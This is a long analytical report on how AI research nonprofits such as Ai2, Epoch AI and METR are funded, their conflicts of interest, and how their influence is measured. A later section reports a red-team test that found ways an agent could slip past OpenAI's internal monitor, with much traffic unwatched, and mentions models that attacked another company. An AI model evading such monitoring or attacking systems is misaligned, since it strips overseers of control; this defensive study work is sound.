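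The existing evidence does not settle the question. Claude achieved its 52-fold speedup on a task where a computer can measure success, and models have improved fastest on tasks of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. If reviewers began to accept the papers, the case for limits on development would become much stronger.

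## Money, computing power and staff

Training an open model, writing test questions and inspecting a company's records all cost money, and the groups that do this work have little to sell. They rely on donors, public grants, paid contracts and gifts from companies.

For a group that trains models, computing can cost as much as a sizeable staff. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertises a postdoctoral post at $159,650 a year. At that salary, the $2.75 million of computing behind the first finished Olmo 3 reasoning model would pay 17 people for a year. Experiments cost extra, and Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that held for Olmo 3, the $2.75 million was the remaining 18%, and the whole effort used about $15 million of computing.

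Groups that mainly measure AI need less computing, and philanthropy pays for much of their work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations since 2022 with stated amounts totaling about $50 million. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave 96% of that. Its latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is almost as large as all its earlier grants to Epoch combined. Epoch also does contract work for AI companies, governments, investors and other nonprofits, but does not publish the contracts' value. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants and puts the profits into its public research.

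Some of the largest recent gifts have come from people and companies that sell computing. The foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has been buying computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave and donating it to universities and nonprofits. The Manila Times' *Nvidia CEO's foundation buys $108 million of AI computing from CoreWeave* (2026) put the value at $108.3 million by May. Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave earlier in the year, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Huang Foundation Donates $108M CoreWeave Compute for AI Research*, so the purchases also brought business to a company Nvidia partly owned.

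### Ai2 in 2026

Ai2 has depended on one family's money for most of its history. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in 2014 and paid for it through a company he owned, and his estate later took over the funding. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions, which launched publicly in August 2025.

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 told its roughly 200 staff that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since July 2023, was leaving. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, left too. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive, a job Clark had done in 2022. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit",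 and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donations.

Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi and Lebrecht for its Superintelligence team, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's Molmo models for images and text. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington.

Unnamed people with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its annual funding for Ai2's work as a whole with funding based on proposals from the institute. They said the fund was likely to prefer practical uses of AI to open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund neither confirmed nor denied the move to proposals, but said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its wider strategy.

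Hilf said that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, so running out of money was not why the researchers left. How Ai2 would be funded after 2026 may have mattered more. An institute with general annual funding can try many experiments and abandon most of them. Grants for that kind of work are harder to win, because applicants usually have to say in advance what a project will produce.

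Ai2 describes the year as a renewal of its mission. In an interview Ai2 (2026) published in May, Clark said open models remained fundamental because they let scientists study how AI systems work. Clark planned to concentrate on understanding models and making them more reliable, as well as on scientific research tools, robotics and environmental work. Some staff have also returned, including Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, who came back as a research lead. Beltagy said the team planned to work on new architectures and larger-scale pretraining, among other things.

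Much of that work depends on the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, a five-year project to build open models for researchers. It has $152 million, with $77 million from Nvidia and $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Ai2 leads it with four universities, in Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Washington state. Hajishirzi had been one of its leaders, but Hilf and Clark said the project would continue. Its cluster of Nvidia processors came online in May. Ai2 says the project supported Olmo Hybrid and Molmo 2.

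Ai2's newer money is mostly for applied work. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* that in November Google gave the institute about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. According to Ai2, the funding came from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Ai2's job advertisement *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* offers a base salary of $166,000 to $250,000 for someone to rebuild the institute's approach to partnerships. The Fund for Science and Technology is supporting a biology programme described in the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. This support fits the preference that GeekWire's sources described.

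Ai2 still releases open models, including the Olmicro models on 30 November. But its work on general-purpose models now depends heavily on one five-year award, half of it funded by a chip company.

### Public computers and company budgets

Several governments offer researchers computing time. In 2023 a US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) costing $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF has run a much smaller pilot since January 2024, using government machines and donations from companies, including $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Europe has focused more on building public supercomputers. Switzerland's Alps, on which ETH Zurich and EPFL trained Apertus, has more than 10,000 Nvidia processors. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 and cost about €500 million. Climate scientists, physicists and other researchers also use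 these machines, so an AI team gets only part of one for a limited time.

Training budgets show how far this goes. The number of computing operations needed to train a language model is roughly:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. For Olmo 3 32B, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.8 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing Olmo's $2.75 million by that number gives a price per operation for estimating what other models would cost at the same rate.

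| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Cost at Olmo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $2.75 million |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About $6 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About $16 million |
| Smallest "frontier" model under California's SB 53 | – | – | 10²⁶ | About $250 million |

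*Estimates from the formula. They exclude salaries and failed experiments, and newer processors or less efficient designs would change the price.*

A model that barely reached California's threshold would need about 90 times as much computing power as Olmo 3. Its final training run alone would cost more than Ai2 and its partners will receive from the NSF and Nvidia over five years. If exploratory work again took 82% of the total, the whole effort would cost about $1.4 billion, so the doubts of Ai2's board are understandable.

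Marin is the most ambitious attempt to approach company scale with donated computing. It began at Stanford, but Open Athena, a nonprofit founded in 2024, now employs all the project's full-time engineers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model trained on computing from the Huangs' foundation. The model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so it takes less computing to train than Apertus. Anyone can follow the run online. The team also published a prediction of the model's score, based on runs 300 times smaller. Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December.

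Gifts on this scale depend on a few donors. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in autumn 2026. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) expects Nvidia's funding for open models to dry up. Lambert thinks the company still has a commercial reason to support them, because it doesn't want to depend on a few large customers that might design their own chips. But its new leaders have more urgent problems. The Huangs' foundation is separate from Nvidia, and the cluster for Ai2's project is already running, so any cuts would probably hurt future projects most.

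Lambert also quotes Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, on why nobody has spent a few billion dollars on a leading open American model: "It's not money, it's talent, man." Patel argues that most of the best people already work at a handful of companies. He also argues that spending more does not guarantee a better model, since Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have regularly fallen behind Chinese laboratories with smaller budgets.

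### Staff who leave, and PhDs who stay

The departures from Ai2 support Patel's argument, although money and talent are hard to separate when researchers move to get more computing power. Not everyone who leaves a nonprofit joins a large company. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Epoch AI, left to start Apollo Research. According to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for training AI to do people's jobs. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that creating such companies was not Epoch's purpose but that it was natural for staff to move in different directions.

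These are individual cases, and figures for new graduates give a different impression. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index found that 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022 and 20% into academia. The 2026 edition found that the recent increase in new PhDs went to academia. Both findings can be true. If industry hires as many graduates as before and universities take the additional ones, academia's share grows, but most graduates may still go into industry.

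The newer finding gives good reason to doubt that companies are draining universities of all their young researchers. It doesn't show why the change happened, which may be because universities became more attractive or because companies hired fewer beginners. It also doesn't measure the loss of senior people such as Hajishirzi. A new graduate could not replace Hajishirzi's experience of running large training projects. Professors who keep a university post while working for a company reduce that loss for students, but they then have an employer with a stake in their research.

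### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25%; no earlier model had exceeded 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding only after OpenAI's announcement.

In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint posted on the forum LessWrong, a contributor reported that people who wrote problems had been told to keep the problems confidential, and that most believed only Epoch would have the questions and answers. Some people named as authors on the benchmark's paper apparently knew nothing about OpenAI's role.

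In January 2025 Epoch set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. It owned them all and could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was preparing as a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, but the contract had not stopped it from telling the contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

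Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model, which can also inflate a score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

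The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used more computing power per problem, an earlier version of the model and possibly a different set of problems in its own test, so the lower score does not prove that the company cheated. But its announcement did not include enough information for outsiders to separate these explanations.

The 50-problem holdout set can reveal serious cheating but could easily miss a modest advantage. If a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems, its holdout score would have to fall to about 12% before the gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

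Epoch AI has accepted much of the criticism. Sevilla wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer companies equal access and tell all contributors who was paying. Its FrontierMath page now has a notice about OpenAI's access. OpenAI still works with Epoch, and in 2026 commissioned it to audit FrontierMath's data and to work on checking answers for a set of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind also paid Epoch that year to evaluate a mathematics system.

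Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor companies. It argues that these investments would give it more money if AI advanced quickly, when its work would matter most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a small financial interest in how investors react to its influential data on AI progress.

### Accenture and METR

Accenture, a large consulting firm, evaluates Anthropic and receives payment from it. In December 2025 the two companies also announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. A harsh evaluation could therefore cost Accenture fees and hurt the reputation of a product it helps sell.

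Defenders of paid evaluations mainly point to accounting, where companies have long paid the firms that audit them. Payment also lets an evaluator hire enough people for a large job. But financial auditors work under established standards and can be sued or lose their licences if they approve false accounts. AI evaluators have few comparable rules, although California is now drafting some. Until such rules apply, a favourable report from a paid partner deserves less weight than the same report from a group with nothing to gain.

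METR refuses money from frontier AI companies and relies on donations. In 2024 it received $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by TED. But companies have given it free access to their models and credits for running them, which it needs for its tests. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw this help.

METR's critics worry more about its links with effective altruism and about personal ties, such as the Hugging Face investigator's marriage to Paul Christiano. METR responds by citing its funding and noting that the investigation ended before Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

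The two criticisms point to opposite biases, since friendships with company staff might make an evaluator too lenient and a shared belief that AI is extremely dangerous might make it too alarmed. Both are hard to avoid in such a small field, where Epoch has built a software benchmark for METR and one of Epoch's founders now runs Apollo. Publishing data partly addresses the problem. The Berkeley statisticians who criticised METR's time horizons could test its assumptions themselves, but outsiders cannot repeat an investigation that relied on a company's private records.

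### What the proposed remedies would fix

| Remedy | Conflict it removes or reduces | Conflicts it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funds | A company chooses and pays its own evaluator | Dependence on the industry as a whole; personal ties |
| Government payment | Evaluators depend on AI companies for income | Political pressure; personal ties; hopes of a company job |
| Cooling-off periods | An evaluator hopes for a job at the company under assessment | Fees; donors' interests; past jobs, friendships and marriages |

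In a pooled fund, several companies contribute and an independent board decides which evaluators to pay. This would suit a case like Accenture's, because Anthropic could not reward or punish a particular evaluator. A pooled fund works only if companies cannot stop paying when they dislike the results, so a compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary gifts. The existing voluntary version, the AI Safety Fund, is small. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists promised it a little over $10 million, less than half of Epoch's latest grant.

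Government funding would make research groups more independent of companies, provided the money was public. The NAIRR pilot relies partly on company donations, and Nvidia supplies half the budget of Ai2's project. Officials can also favour evaluators who share their views, and a new administration can cut a programme. Multi-year grants from an agency with independent reviewers would reduce these risks.

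Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest over future jobs, but they may discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators, since companies pay well and can offer far more computing power. A ban that covers only the company a person has recently assessed would discourage fewer researchers than one covering the whole industry.

None of these measures would have solved FrontierMath's main problem, which was that one competitor owned the test and could see the answers. Epoch's promises of equal access, ownership and disclosure address it more directly. For personal ties, the obvious rule is that evaluators should declare them and stay out of assessments where a close relative has a role at the company. Under that rule, a board seat that came later would not have excluded the investigator married to Christiano.

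## How influence on companies and governments is measured

The donors and public agencies that fund this research want to know whether it changes what companies and governments do. A group's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its work. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people count proxies such as citations, downloads and mentions in official documents.

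### Citations

A citation shows only that one paper mentions another. The later paper may build on the earlier one, criticise it or list it as background, and a citation count treats all three alike. It also misses any company that uses an idea without publishing a paper.

The best-known historical figures come from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023). The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and companies' share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A paper with nine university authors and one company author counts towards the 38%, though Ahmed and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of an industry paper. Both figures measure participation in research and don't track whose ideas other people used.

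*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites an earlier estimate that AI papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as other AI papers. Companies can afford to build popular models, and a paper that introduces one is cited by almost everyone who uses the model, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that company papers have better ideas.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded papers, and examined the citations those papers made and received. Papers funded by large technology companies had higher citation impact, relied more on recent work, and drew more on other papers funded by such companies. If company-funded researchers mostly read one another, universities and nonprofits will have a harder time influencing them.

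Company-funded papers can cite each other often because those papers are popular with everyone, not only because the field is insular. Suppose company-funded papers make up 10% of the literature but receive 25% of the references in other company-funded papers and 20% of the references in all other papers. Popularity then explains most of the gap between 10% and 25%, and company-funded authors cite these papers only 1.25 times as often as other authors do. Subject also matters, since most of the relevant work on large language models is recent and much of it comes from companies.

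Citation studies are least informative about nonprofits that test models. METR publishes many of its findings as web pages, which citation databases often miss, and a company that acts on a private report has no reason to cite it.

### Downloads and derived models

Downloads show interest in a model from people who never write papers. But Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so a program that reloads a model every night can add hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads it once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Counts of derived models, which people make by training an existing model further, depend on developers naming the parent model. They also usually leave out models that learned from another model's answers, as Olmo 3 did from DeepSeek R1's.

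In *Who Powers Open-Source AI Research?*, Wolf and Ríos (2026) tried to measure which open models and datasets researchers rely on. They examined 6,524 papers featured on Hugging Face in 2025, which were linked to 9,154 models and 3,206 datasets. OpenMed, a medical AI project, ranked first among providers, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen. Google ranked 20th for models, and Microsoft did not appear.

That ranking seems a poor measure of influence. OpenMed's share implies about 255 models, so the method seems to favour developers who upload many variants. A paper's page on Hugging Face lists models whose descriptions link to the paper. If the data came from those lists, a developer could rank highly by uploading hundreds of models that link to its own paper, even if nobody else used them. Unsloth, in third place, is known largely for converting other developers' models into more convenient formats,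 so it may be getting credit for their work.

Records of actual use are better, but they cover only part of the market. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August, measured by tokens, were open-weight. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from a company. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often.

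### Benchmarks in company reports

When Anthropic publishes a score on Humanity's Last Exam, it shows that the company considers the test worth reporting, but not that the test affected the model's training or the decision to release it. Companies also choose which scores to publish, and a flawed benchmark can appear in as many reports as a good one.

A company's spending on a benchmark is stronger evidence of influence. OpenAI paid to repair SWE-bench, an academic benchmark, so that it could use the test in its risk assessments. It is unlikely to have done this just for a score to advertise. SWE-bench clearly influenced how OpenAI measured its models, but showing that it influenced a decision about a model would require a record of a release that OpenAI delayed or changed because of a score.

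### Mentions in policy documents

Databases such as Overton search government and think-tank publications for references to research. They can find citations that an academic database would miss, but they may count a passing mention in a think tank's report the same as a reference that shaped a law. Officials also cite research to support decisions they have already made, and the databases don't record informal advice, such as a phone call to a legislator's adviser.

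The drafting history of a text is better evidence of influence than the number of citations in it. California's SB 53 cites the state's expert report, but only the provisions that first appeared after the report could have come from it. Researchers can also cite their own work. Rishi Bommasani helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index and was a lead writer of the California report, so a reference to the index in that report would not be independent evidence of its influence.

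### Two methods that companies adopted

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has one of the clearest paths from a university to company models. Stanford researchers published it in May 2023. At the time, companies that trained chatbots on people's preferences usually began with a separate reward model, which predicted the answers people would like. They then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot earn high rewards without drifting too far from its starting point. Mathematicians already knew the ideal solution to that second step:

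P(y) = P₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here, r(y) is the reward for an answer y, P₀ and P are the chatbot's probabilities before and after training, β limits how far it drifts, and Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities:

r(y) = β log(P(y)/P₀(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it requires adding up every possible answer. But a preference depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels out. The Stanford team could therefore train the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Ai2 used the same quantity for Olmo 3, adjusted for the length of the answers.

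Meta credited the Stanford paper on direct preference optimization (DPO) in its 2024 report on Llama 3. Meta had tried the standard reinforcement learning method and found that DPO needed less computing power and worked better. Alibaba used DPO for Qwen 2.5, and OpenAI began offering it to customers who wanted to customise its models, though that does not show whether OpenAI uses DPO to train its own models.

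Something similar to DPO would probably have appeared anyway. Earlier in the same month, Google researchers had published SLiC-HF, which could also train a model directly on pairs of answers, using a different formula. Others also deserve some credit for DPO's spread. According to Nathan Lambert, who worked on it, Ai2's Tülu 2 was the first public model to use DPO well at 70 billion parameters (Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*). Stanford most likely contributed by giving companies a simpler method some months sooner.

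The case for Ai2's influence on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is weaker. Ai2 named the method in its Tülu 3 paper in November 2024, but two months earlier OpenAI had released o1, which it had trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 paper described the method as a simpler form of earlier approaches, including work by Stanford and Google researchers and by Meta. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which used automatic checks of mathematics and code, but it had very little time to build R1 in response to Tülu 3, which had come out only two months before.

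Companies adopted Ai2's abbreviation, RLVR, which appears, for example, in Moonshot's report on Kimi K2. A shared name makes methods easier to discuss and compare, but a company that uses it did not necessarily learn the technique from Ai2. Ai2 also drew on companies' work, training Olmo 3 with a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO. Lambert admits that Ai2 was too slow to react to reasoning models, even though it had been doing similar work.

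How much credit an inventor deserves depends partly on how many others were close to the same idea. If three other groups are working on it, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it in any month, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27% a month. Without the inventor, the idea would then appear after an average of 3.7 months. With only one other group, the average wait would be ten months. By this reasoning, a university has more influence when it works on a problem that few companies are studying, even if its paper gets fewer citations.

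### METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring

A documented change of decision is better evidence of influence than any of these counts, but the research must still be shown to have caused it. OpenAI uses an AI model to review what its internal agents do and flag misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of this system by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The researchers found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. OpenAI later extended the system to many more of its training runs.

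| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | The test begins. The system does not cover reinforcement learning runs. The attack on Hugging Face becomes public the same day. |
| 11 August | The test ends. It produces a 61-page internal report. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces wider monitoring and a pause in some reinforcement learning. |
| 22 October | METR publishes a short account of the test. |
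| 29 October | OpenAI describes a system that covers every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. |

*Dates from Rein and Kaufman, press reports and OpenAI's announcements. The coverage described on 29 October comes from OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).*

The order of events fits the idea that the test caused the change, but there is a strong rival explanation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August measures to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI was already changing the monitoring system during the test. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reported that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. A company is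 more likely to accept that much extra computing after its models have attacked another company than because of one outside report.

The test probably had more effect on smaller repairs. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not checked this. Constantin's *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had spotted one of the gaps before the test began, so the test deserves only part of the credit. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system". OpenAI therefore gives the testers some credit for the improvements but not for the decision to expand.

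OpenAI's internal records could resolve much of this question. If a plan from before 21 July already included reinforcement learning runs, the test did not cause that change. If engineers added them after reading the report and cited it as the reason, the test probably caused the change. If other companies that had suffered similar incidents widened their monitoring without an outside test, the incidents would be the better explanation.

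Outsiders cannot make most of these checks. METR had agreed to publish only a brief account, and OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential. Still, outside access gave the public a figure to compare with OpenAI's own, which it would not otherwise have had. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic fell outside its monitor's coverage. The researchers estimated that, from May to July, around 10% of the traffic the monitor was supposed to cover went unwatched, though the estimate is uncertain and the two figures cover different periods.

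### Lambert's account of Olmo

Olmo always trailed the frontier, but Lambert, who helped lead the models' post-training, thinks it had a lasting effect. In a farewell essay in Interconnects, Lambert describes Ai2's best work as research infrastructure. By publishing how it trained its models, Ai2 let other researchers investigate questions its own staff would never have had time for. Lambert recalls visiting a leading university where many graduate students were building on Olmo, and argues that open research gives people the language to understand AI and trains the next generation.

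Lambert spent years working on Olmo and plans to keep working on open models, so has inside knowledge of the project but also an interest in the answer. The students who come to talk to a visiting Olmo developer are also more likely than others to use Olmo. But some of Lambert's remarks are easier to trust because they go against Lambert's interest. Lambert concedes that Olmo was far from the frontier even among models of similar size, that fully open post-training methods are about as far behind as they have ever been, and that Lambert often gets more credit for Ai2's success than is deserved.

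Independent research supports the central claim. Georgia Tech's study of social reasoning needed Olmo's training data, and Goodfire's work on harmful answers needed its preference data and checkpoints. Neither group could have done the same work on Qwen, whose developer does not publish these materials. These studies are better evidence than a download count because they depended on Ai2's decision to release more than weights.

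However, it is evidence of influence on researchers, not on companies' willingness to be open. Companies have adopted some of Ai2's methods and terms but not its main principle. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### How companies influence academic research

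Influence also runs from companies to universities. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* attributes companies' dominance of AI research to their advantages in data, computing power and staff. Universities without these resources have to borrow them or choose problems that need less.

Even a free model can shape what academics find. Researchers prefer models that are capable, easy to download and familiar to reviewers, so many of them study the same few. Alibaba's Qwen models had improved when trained with random rewards, but Ai2 could not reproduce those gains on Olmo. Alibaba's training data may therefore partly explain a result that had been attributed to reinforcement learning.

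Companies have more direct control over research when they decide what evaluators can see. OpenAI makes that decision for its embedded evaluators, so they may study a question they can answer with the available records instead of the one that matters most. Grants and contracts can also affect what groups study, even without any pressure on the results. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath's problems, and Google paid Ai2 to adapt a weather model. Both projects may be worthwhile, but they leave the staff involved less time for other work.

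The prospect of a job at a company influences people before the company pays them. A doctoral student who hopes to join OpenAI has good reason to choose a subject that OpenAI recruits for. Lambert describes people who once wanted to be professors but now feel they have to go into industry for the money. That is one person's impression, and a student may choose to study language models simply out of interest.

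A better test of these motives would compare researchers who narrowly won company grants with those who narrowly missed them, and see whether the two groups' subjects diverged over the following years. Counting papers on subjects that companies favour would not separate the motives. The comparison would require companies to release their lists of unsuccessful applicants, which they rarely do.
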